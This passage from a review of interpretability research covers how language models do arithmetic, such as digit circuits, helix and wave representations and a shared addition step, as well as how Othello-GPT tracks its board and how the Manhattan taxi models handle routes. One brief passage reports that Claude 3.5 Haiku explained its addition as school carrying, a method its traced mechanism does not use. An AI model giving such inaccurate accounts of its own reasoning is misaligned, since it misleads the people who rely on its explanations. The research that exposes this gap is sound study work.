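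Baeumel and colleagues suggested that many heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. This explains some heuristics well, but it works less well for neuron 1647 in layer 29. Nikankin and colleagues matched that neuron to results divisible by 8, and divisibility by 8 depends on all three digits. The range from 150 to 180 doesn't correspond to a single digit either.

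Digit circuits are more algorithmic than an unordered bag of heuristics, because each handles a different place value. But they fall short of school addition, which also needs a way to carry. Nobody has shown how a digit circuit adds its two digits, and there are only 100 possible pairs, few enough for a model to handle each with its own rule.

### Carrying

In a supplementary experiment, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit's activity from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12, into 347 + 231. If that circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. The swap mostly favoured 572, with the new last digit and no carry, so the model probably works out carries elsewhere. This doesn't rule out column addition, because a separate component that read the original numbers would correctly detect no carry in 347 + 231.

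Other attempts to find the carry have had mixed results. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested a Llama model for a variable that records whether the units digits produce a carry. A signal appeared in the middle layers, but it was probably the tens digit of the answer, which matched the carry perfectly in the test problems. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. In 347 + 415, the last two digits of each number add up to 62, so the carry into the hundreds would start as 0.62 and become 0. A value of 0.9 is close to 1 in the model's representation, so noise could easily push it up to the next carry. A model that works this way has a general but unreliable method for carrying.

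Nikankin and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time, since the school method depends on separating the digits. Such models also have an easier task at each step, because they write only one digit. Baeumel and colleagues examined one of them, Gemma 2 9B, as it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. They found a very large hundreds circuit, a smaller tens circuit that mostly faded after four layers and may check for a carry, and no units circuit.

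That would fit *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), in which Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann found that models look only one digit ahead for carries, however they split numbers into tokens. One digit is usually enough, but not for working out whether 147 + 255 begins with 3 or 4. The tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit depends on a carry from the units, two places away. School addition avoids this problem by starting with the units, but a model that writes one digit at a time has to start with the hundreds.

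## Arithmetic studied through number representations and reuse across tasks

School addition works on digits because people write numbers as digits. A model that reads 226 as a single token need not add this way, and it could use a general procedure very different from adding columns and carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed such a procedure in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Nikankin and colleagues had labelled individual neurons, but Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how a model represents a number and then looked for the parts of the model that use that representation.

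### Numbers as positions on dials

A number can be represented by a row of dials, each with one hand, and a ruler for overall size. On one dial, the hand goes round once every ten numbers, so it shows the last digit. On another, it goes round once every two numbers, so it shows whether the number is even or odd. With a few more dials, the readings together identify the number.

To look for such dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and searched its activity after the first layer for repeating patterns. Patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100, partly because that pattern was strong and partly because people count in tens. They also found a component that rose in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99. Put together, these give

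$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{T}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \ldots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and the first entry, *a*, gives the position along a line. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, *B*(*a*) has nine entries. The matrix *C*, which the researchers fitted to the model, maps these entries into the residual stream. The name comes from the helix that a point traces when it circles while moving along a line.

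Repeating patterns are weak evidence by themselves. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined. The peaks also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, even though a table of counts can't add. The researchers then compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 pattern, yet a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from it any better than chance. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A pattern can be strong on average even when numbers that share a last digit are so scattered that the groups for different digits overlap.

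The interventions are therefore more informative. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J one sum, replaced its activity at the first number with activity from a different sum, and measured how much the logit of the other sum's answer rose. They repeated this with the fitted helix in place of the real activity. For comparison, they tried a polynomial and the nine principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

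| Task | Real activity | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *x* − *a* = 0, find *x* | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, a helix described by nine values per number reproduces most of the effect of the model's full activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. For multiplication, division and the simple equation, the principal components did better than the helix, and the model probably relies on something besides the helix for these tasks.

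### Adding by turning the hands

The Clock algorithm adds two numbers on dials by starting each hand at the position of the first number and turning it by the amount for the second. Researchers had already found this algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do. The table shows the steps for 18 + 4.

| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum | Answers that fit |
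|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7, which wraps to 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 and so on |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12, which wraps to 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22, with 21 and 23 very close |

In principle, the period-100 dial alone can represent any answer below 100. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would turn 22 into 21 or 23. On the period-2 dial, neighbours point in opposite directions, so they are easier to tell apart. The long period gives the answer's rough size, and the short periods make it precise. No dial has to pass a carry to another, because each hand turns independently.

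Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process through GPT-J's layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and MLPs from layer 19 onwards turn it into logits. At some layers, the nine-value helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activity better than 27 principal components did.

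They also modelled individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for it to complete 80% of the prompts. They fitted the input to each of these neurons with a sum of straight lines and waves:

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \{a,\; b,\; a+b\}} \left[\, c_t\, t + \sum_{T \,\in\, \{2,\,5,\,10,\,100\}} c_{Tt} \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right)\right]$$

The *c* terms set the strength of each part, and *d* sets where each wave peaks. When the researchers replaced the model's real values with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. That is a good result for such a simple formula, though it leaves the rest of the performance unexplained.

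A more important gap is the step that combines the angles. Turning a hand requires multiplication, as in

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the model uses an identity like this one but could not isolate the calculation. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply two inputs directly. Each neuron adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. If that function were squaring, the total cos *α* + cos *β* would produce the term 2 cos *α* cos *β*, which equals cos(*α* + *β*) + cos(*α* − *β*), and other neurons could cancel the unwanted part. The functions used in practice only approximate squaring, so the multiplication may be spread over many neurons. In a model trained on modular addition, *Assign and Add* (2026) found neurons whose inputs closely matched a sum of two such cosines. That model's internal activity was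 similar whether a problem contained numbers or variables that stood for them.

The evidence was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for *a* + *b* had less influence on the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought this might be because Llama's neurons, unlike those in the other two models, each compute two quantities and multiply them.

### Six months after August

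Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so one would expect the model to move halfway round that circle instead.

The tests covered months, weekdays, times on the 24-hour clock and ordinary sums. The model's errors already suggested that it wasn't moving round a circle, where the step from December to January is the same as any other. It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when the count ran past December. For hours, the figures were 100% and 61%, and for weekdays 95% and 65%.

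To find where the calculation happens, the researchers used training to find sets of at most 16 directions in the residual stream that carried the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. Patching along one set should change only the quantity it carries. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change either input separately. Just after it, they could change the answer but mostly could not change the inputs separately. Tests on weekdays, hours and ordinary sums pointed to the same layer. Just after the layer 18 MLP, they could not reliably find a circular representation of the answer at the last token, and one appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

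If all four tasks use the same addition step, activity from one task should work in another. Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions.

- **From sums to months.** They took the activity for "6 + 8 =" and patched it into a question about months. The model should answer February, whatever the question. It gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours alike, and for months it did about as well as on ordinary questions.
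- **From months to sums.** They patched the activity for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model should answer 14, and over 60% of these patches produced the predicted number or that number plus 100. None of them made the model name a month.

The researchers had found the directions for each task separately, so the fitting had not taught the model to turn 14 into February. Patching also separated questions that share an answer. For example, March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and the model gave different numbers for the two. For some questions that the model got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, 63% of patches still produced the right sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum (30 in this example) into a month.

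The weekday results were less tidy because the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They also didn't examine questions that count backwards or how the model converts a sum into a month.

### The 28 neurons

Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of layer 18's MLP, did most of the addition in that layer. Every neuron that mattered for months, weekdays or hours also mattered for ordinary sums, except one hours neuron that the researchers set aside. Deleting the 28 reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second case involved two large numbers, so the set of 28 probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

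Each neuron fires every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers as the sum rises, and writes to the dial that has the same period. On "four hours after 18:00", the neurons for each period push in various directions, but their outputs add up to an arrow that points close to the right place. The period-2 arrow points to even numbers, and the period-5 and period-10 arrows both point to 2, as in the table above. The period-20 arrow also points to 2, which leaves 2, 22 and 42 as candidates, and longer periods can separate those.

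Individual neurons may perform the missing multiplication. For questions about time, 17 of the 28 neurons compute two quantities, one from each input, and multiply them. In neuron 8887, one quantity responds to hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the other to additions that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as six or eleven hours. The cosine identity needs products of this kind, although nobody has shown that the neurons together compute it. For ordinary sums, both quantities in every neuron depend on both numbers, which makes the calculation harder to follow.

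Feucht and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's circular representations of numbers on ordinary sums, then used the probes to change those representations during questions about months. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should make the model answer June. This worked on average, but they had to make the circular signals ten times as strong as normal, and it largely failed on some questions. Later layers evidently use other information too.

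### Two paths through 36 + 59

Researchers who traced two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model from Anthropic, described it differently. Using features from a sparse dictionary instead of neurons, they found that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

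The last-digit features amount to a memorised addition table. The researchers described the whole process as several heuristics that build on one another. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

The two paths look much like the dials, with the rough path corresponding to the long periods and the last-digit path to the short ones. But the same computation may appear as a table of cases or as a few waves depending on the method, because a sparse dictionary favours features that are active on few inputs, while a cosine fit can return only cosines.

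### Range and remainder rules as waves

The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found raise the same possibility. Many of the neurons they describe respond either to a range of results or to a remainder, and a wave could produce both patterns. A neuron fires when its input is high enough, so one that receives a wave fires around each crest.

Their neuron for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 could, for example, receive a period-100 wave with a crest at 165 and fire when the wave is above 0.59. The wave falls to that height 15 numbers either side of the crest, so the neuron would fire from 150 to 180. A remainder rule needs several waves with short periods. A period-10 wave with a crest at 8 has a height of 1 for results that end in 8, but 0.81 for results that end in 7 or 9. Adding waves of periods 5 and 2, also with crests at 8, brings the total to 3 for results that end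 in 8 and at most 0.5 for any other.

This translation makes sense of a rule that otherwise looks arbitrary. One of the neurons active on 226 − 68 fires when the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 on division by 50, a pattern that a period-50 wave with a crest at 15 would produce. The dials could also explain how a neuron responds to the last digit of a result that the model hasn't produced yet. Earlier layers may have already turned a dial's hand to match the result, and the neuron could respond to the hand's position.

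Evidence on timing fits this order. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that, from about layer 19 onward, could distinguish sums within a narrow range almost perfectly. The right answer first became the model's top choice between layers 23 and 31. Many heuristic neurons in late layers could therefore be converting a sum into a token.

The two accounts can be tested against each other because a wave, unlike a range, repeats. A period-100 wave that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so the neuron should also fire for results near those numbers. Nikankin and colleagues describe only the band from 150 to 180, so the neuron must receive something besides a period-100 wave. But the month patches that produced 114 as well as 14 are what one would expect if the longest period is 100, since both numbers fall at the same point on every wave.

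Some rules can't be expressed using periodic features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, one neuron matched results divisible by 8. Those periods all divide 100, so the features have the same values for 108 and 208, but only 208 is divisible by 8. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a simple wave either.

Before the helix paper appeared, Nikankin and colleagues called Fourier features "only a partial view" of the mechanism, in response to an earlier study of models with extra training on arithmetic. Later results partly support them, since the helix did less well on multiplication and division. They had also found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark have so far tested the wave account only on sums of numbers below 100, the point at which GPT-J's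 representation changes sharply.

For addition in that range, the waves are probably the better description. They explain how rules with different labels fit together, and they correctly predict the effect of removing some of the neurons. When Feucht and colleagues deleted only the two period-2 neurons, which separate odd from even, the model's probability moved from the right month to the months on either side. An unordered list of rules gives no reason to expect such errors.

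### A shared subroutine

The addition step also appears outside sums and calendars. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute an observation would end. It was also active in academic citations. For example, the model can use the year the journal *Polymer* began to work out that volume 36 appeared in 1995. When researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

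Naganna and colleagues tested reuse more systematically by comparing arithmetic written in symbols, Python code and words. In each of their three models, the answer became readable at the same layer in all three formats. The overlap between formats was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and shrank as the researchers included less important ones. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were nearly enough to solve the problems, provided that the attention heads and the earlier layers stayed intact. Randomly chosen neurons did far worse.

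*A geometric calculator*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire about the month experiments, attributes such reuse to the limited number of parameters, which is consistent with the argument from description length.

But the mechanism that the tasks share is a subroutine that adds two numbers. It doesn't compare outcomes, as a planner would. Patching a different number of months into the question changes the answer because the number is an input to a fixed calculation, like the destination in the grid-city algorithm.

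Either a shared planner or a bag of heuristics could use this addition subroutine, for example to add up the travel times along a route. It matters more here how the model decides when to add and what to add. Given (4 + 5) × 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 9, and some of its features promote 9 as the answer, but others mark the expression as unfinished, and the model goes on to 27. Nobody has worked out how a model recognises that a citation or a column of figures calls for addition. It could use one general procedure or a separate cue for each kind of text.

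The result still makes a shared planner somewhat more plausible than if months, hours and sums each had their own arithmetic. But addition is easy to share because it is common in text, its inputs always take the same form, and its central step fits in a single layer. A search that had to work for chess, travel and contracts would have none of these advantages.

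## Othello: rules tied to single squares

A shared planner needs a model of a changing situation, which addition does not require. Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts Othello moves, has such a model and seems to build much of it from narrow rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves, without showing it a board or explaining the rules. It has eight layers and about 25 million parameters.

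Nobody in those games was trying to win, so strategy doesn't help predict the moves. The ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability. As with tic-tac-toe, the task puts no pressure on a network to develop a planner. But Othello-GPT needs to track the board, because a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

### A board that researchers can read and edit

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer worked well, but linear ones did not. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes reached about 75% accuracy when classifying squares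 as black, white or empty, and 99% by the middle layers when classifying them as mine, theirs or empty.

Some of that accuracy is easy to reach, because the list of moves already shows which squares are full. For comparison, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a linear probe on the raw list. It avoided 79% of the errors that come from always guessing a square's most common state, while a probe on the network's activations avoided 97.5%. So the network works out much of what the list leaves implicit.

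The network also uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc in that representation by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the residual stream, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had already shown that such edits can work even for boards that no legal game could produce, which a table of memorised games could not explain.

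Brodjian and colleagues found that a single edit works best in the middle of the network and fails in later layers. The network therefore seems to work out the board first and the legal moves second. But these stages overlap. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the board to scratch paper that several layers fill in while others are already using it. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, a correct set of moves often appeared in an earlier layer than a fully correct board. By then most empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them from simpler cues.

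### The rule for A4

Working out which squares are empty is easy, because a filled square never becomes empty again. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, attention heads in the first layer pass along that a move has appeared in the list. Working out who owns a filled square is harder, because discs keep changing owners.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from a 2024 project to reverse-engineer the network, traces how it settles the owner of one disc. Early in one game, the probe gave roughly equal probabilities to "mine" and "theirs" for the disc on C4 after layer 0, the first layer. After layer 1, it correctly read "theirs". The largest contribution came from neuron 421 in layer 1, known as L1N421, which follows this rule:

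*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs.*

These four squares form a line running inwards from the edge of the board. A move to A4 must flip at least one disc, and the discs next to it on this line are good candidates. Any disc it flips now belongs to the player who just moved, the opponent of the player about to move. But the rule can be wrong, because the move may have flipped discs along the edge or on a diagonal instead.

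In 13 of 50 test games, B4 or C4 was not "theirs" after a move at A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty and neuron L1N421 did not fire. In the other seven, at least one of the discs was "mine", but the neuron fired and pushed the board representation in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the error each time, usually by layer 3 or 4.

The study also explains how the network checks B4. Three attention heads signal whether B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. If it doesn't, a neuron in layer 0, L0N377, fires and inhibits L1N421. The study did not trace the corresponding check for C4.

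L1N421 doesn't apply its rule anywhere else on the board, so other neurons must handle the same arrangement one column over. Even at A4, the rule explained only 20–25% of the change in the probe's reading of C4. Other neurons pushed squares on the same line in the same direction.

The project's researchers conjectured that the network determines who owns each square by adding up many rules like this one. In support, they found that the probe's readings often rose and fell over the first five layers, as one would expect if imperfect rules were offsetting each other's errors. But one traced rule is a small sample for a claim about the whole board.

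### Neurons that detect legal moves

The project had broader evidence about how the network turns a board into legal moves. A move is legal if an unbroken line of opposing discs runs from the chosen square to one of the player's own discs. There are 1,036 such patterns, or 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers treated each neuron as a detector for patterns that make one particular move legal, and scored it on 60,000 positions using

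$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here *P* is the share of the neuron's firings in which one of its patterns was present, and *R* is the share of positions with such a pattern in which the neuron fired. The score exceeded 0.99 for 610 neurons. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. The true coverage may be somewhat lower, because a neuron that detects several patterns can score above 0.99 and still miss a rare one.

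Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 slightly lowered the probability of its square, by 1.5% on average, and barely changed the other squares (0.03%). In the last layer, ablation instead raised the square's probability by an average of 15%. The researchers suggested that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities. For example, a move that three different lines make legal might be boosted three times, though it should be no more probable than a move that only one line makes legal.

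Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far. Corners are never legal in the first few moves but often are later, so the move count helps predict which moves are legal even though it isn't part of Othello's rules.

The researchers presented this as an interim report. Their best guess was that the network is just a bag of independent heuristics, but they did not rule out that it also contains a succinct algorithm.

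### Testing and rebuilding the rules

If single neurons carry the rules for flipping discs, the network should still flip the right discs when only the neurons relevant to the current move are working. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tested this prediction. Each rule specified a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 that flips the diagonal as far as C2. Maar matched neurons to rules by their average activity over 10,000 games, then ablated every neuron except those whose rules applied.

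The result was no better than ablating all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons were not ablated. Maar had expected the experiment to succeed and called the outcome "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons carry interpretable rules. "Mild" seems right because the experiment covered only one family of rules, the matching criterion was loose, and Maar had checked the code thoroughly on only one example. The rules were also more exact than the one for A4, which doesn't depend on who owns the disc at the far end, so a network could rely heavily on rough rules like that one and still fail this test.

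Maar also found a mechanism that is much less tied to particular lines of squares. Attention heads copy the owner of each disc from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. If the board representation at one move wrongly shows D3 as white, although Black flipped it two moves earlier, the heads can attend to that flip and correct the error. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention layers on disc ownership 82% of the time. So at least part of the board computation looks more like a general procedure for combining evidence than a list of separate rules.

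In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to replace neurons with explicit rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When the researchers substituted the trees for the neurons they described well, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead made accuracy drop sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

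This experiment is the best evidence that many neurons follow short rules. It is more convincing about how the network chooses moves than about how it works out the board, because the trees received the true board as input. In the early layers, a tree could supply information that the network would normally have to compute. The experiment also left the other neurons in place, so it did not rebuild the whole network from rules.

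Singh and colleagues then ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal and checked whether the network still recognised the move when a different pattern made it legal. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area.

| Effect on the move's probability | Ablated pattern present | Only the other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
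| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The damage was clearly greater for the intended pattern, but the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability. The researchers concluded that they had missed other mechanisms. Results were weaker near the centre of the board, where squares seem to share more neurons.

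### One board from many rules

The rules are piecemeal, but the board representation they help produce is fairly coherent. Singh and colleagues erased the directions that a linear probe used to read the board, then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, so the network apparently has only one linear representation of the board at that layer.

That representation also has more structure than a separate entry for each square. Ordinary linear probes need 192 directions, one for each of the three states of each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from shared parts instead:

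$$\text{score}(s,c) = \mathbf{r}_s^{\top} B\, \mathbf{f}_c$$

The vector **r**ₛ represents a square, **f**꜀ represents one of the three states, and the matrix *B*, which the probe computes from the network's activity, records which state goes with which square. This probe reached 99% accuracy with little more than half the parameters. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares, many more than in control experiments. There would be no reason to expect this geometry from a set of unrelated entries, though Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself stores the board in this form.

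A network can also reuse one board for more than one game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on standard Othello mixed with a variant, such as one in which a move flips only the two end discs of a line. Probe directions fitted to one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. Some move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and a small circuit in the middle layers largely determines which game's rules the network applies. Pushing this circuit towards the variant reduced standard Othello's share of the probability on moves legal in only one game from 0.48 to 0.01, while pushing it towards standard Othello raised that share to 0.68.

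This resembles a goal parameter in that a small change redirects the network's behaviour while most of the network stays the same. But it selects between two learned sets of rules without comparing outcomes. The experiment does support the possibility of a shared model of the situation, which a planner could use even if the network computes that model messily.

A network builds such a model only if training rewards it. The one-layer network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* played legal moves about 95% of the time. A probe could read the board from the network, but its predictions did not depend on that board. Brodjian and colleagues removed flipping from the game, so each disc's colour depended only on its square, and the network did not need to represent colour separately from position. Probes read the board perfectly, but every attempt to edit it failed.

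Even the standard network tracks the board imperfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. They also describe earlier tests of a version trained on championship games. That version sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The standard network may track the board more reliably because it was trained on random games, which contain far more unusual positions than expert games.

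## Navigation: the Manhattan taxi models

Othello-GPT had to track a board but had no goal to pursue, whereas a model giving taxi directions must account for both the taxi's location and its destination. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and concluded that the models gave good directions without a coherent map of the city. Two years later, another group found a nearly complete map inside one of these models.

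### Three kinds of ride

Each training example lists a start, a destination and a series of moves, such as N or SW, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues made three datasets. The first contains the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second contains "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks of 3 to 100 moves from a random intersection, with the stopping point recorded as the destination. The model trained on shortest routes has 12 layers, and the models trained on the other two datasets have 48 each.

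The models produced valid routes for 96–99% of new pairs of start and destination, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the 2.9 million shortest routes in the training data cover about 14% of all possible pairs, and routes between neighbouring pairs overlap heavily. An amortised function could plausibly produce routes for the remaining pairs.

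### Two routes to the same corner

Earlier tests of world models mostly checked whether a model's next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can do well on such a test without tracking the board. Their example was a variant of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

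They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. Suppose one taxi drives north and then east, another drives east and then north, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. From then on, the same moves are legal for both. The compression test samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checks whether the model also gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the second route. A single move at or below that threshold counts as a failure. The distinction test uses taxis in different situations and checks whether the model correctly identifies which continuations are legal for only one of them.

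The researchers also tested detours. At random points in a ride, they replaced the model's move with the legal move it ranked lowest, while making sure the taxi could still reach its destination in time.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours on 1% of moves | Detours on 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 0% |
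| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest-path model handled detours very poorly. Its rides average about 38 moves, so at a detour rate of 1% per move, only about a third of rides contain a detour. About a third of rides failed, so a single detour seems to have been enough to make nearly any ride fail. The random-walk model was far more robust to detours. Lowering the cut-off from 1% to 0.01% raised its compression score to 0.79, while distinction recall stayed at 0.97.

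Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model from its routes for 6,400 pairs of start and destination. An algorithm matched each move to a real street where it could and otherwise added a new one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers built a map from correct routes after randomly mislabelling moves at the model's error rate. This map was much more realistic, so they argued that occasional slips could not explain the model's errors.

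But the control assumes that errors are isolated, so the rest of the route still follows real streets after a mislabelled move. A model that has lost track of its position may give several moves that would make sense from a different corner, and the algorithm then adds a street that doesn't exist to reach that corner. So a model with a good map could also produce a strange drawing if it sometimes lost track of its position.

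Coverage of the study tended to treat its models as one. Quanta Magazine reported that performance "cratered" when researchers blocked 1% of the streets, and attributed this to a "corner-by-corner patchwork of conflicting best guesses" rather than a consistent map. Only the two shortest-path models were that fragile at 1%, while the map drawn in the main part of the paper came from the random-walk model.

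Vafa and colleagues found similar failures in seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning it often judged a new clue differently depending on which of two equivalent sets of clues it had read.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested what a model learns from a small amount of new data. Someone who knows Newton's laws should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on them. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers.

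Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas recovered from the transformer did not resemble this. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. When the researchers applied the same method to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics, and cited the bag-of-heuristics studies of arithmetic and Othello in support.

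To predict the force on a planet, the transformer needed the planet's mass. Its training task, predicting orbits, gave it little reason to learn this, because a planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. The method also tests only what a model uses when it learns a new task, which may be less than what it represents. A transformer trained on Othello moves was no better than an untrained one at using the state of the board to learn new tasks, yet earlier edits to Othello-GPT had shown that such a network can represent the board and use it to choose moves.

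When the researchers trained Othello models to output the whole board, the models often got squares wrong without changing which moves were legal. They seemed to group positions by their legal next moves. The taxi model did something similar.

### The map inside the random-walk model

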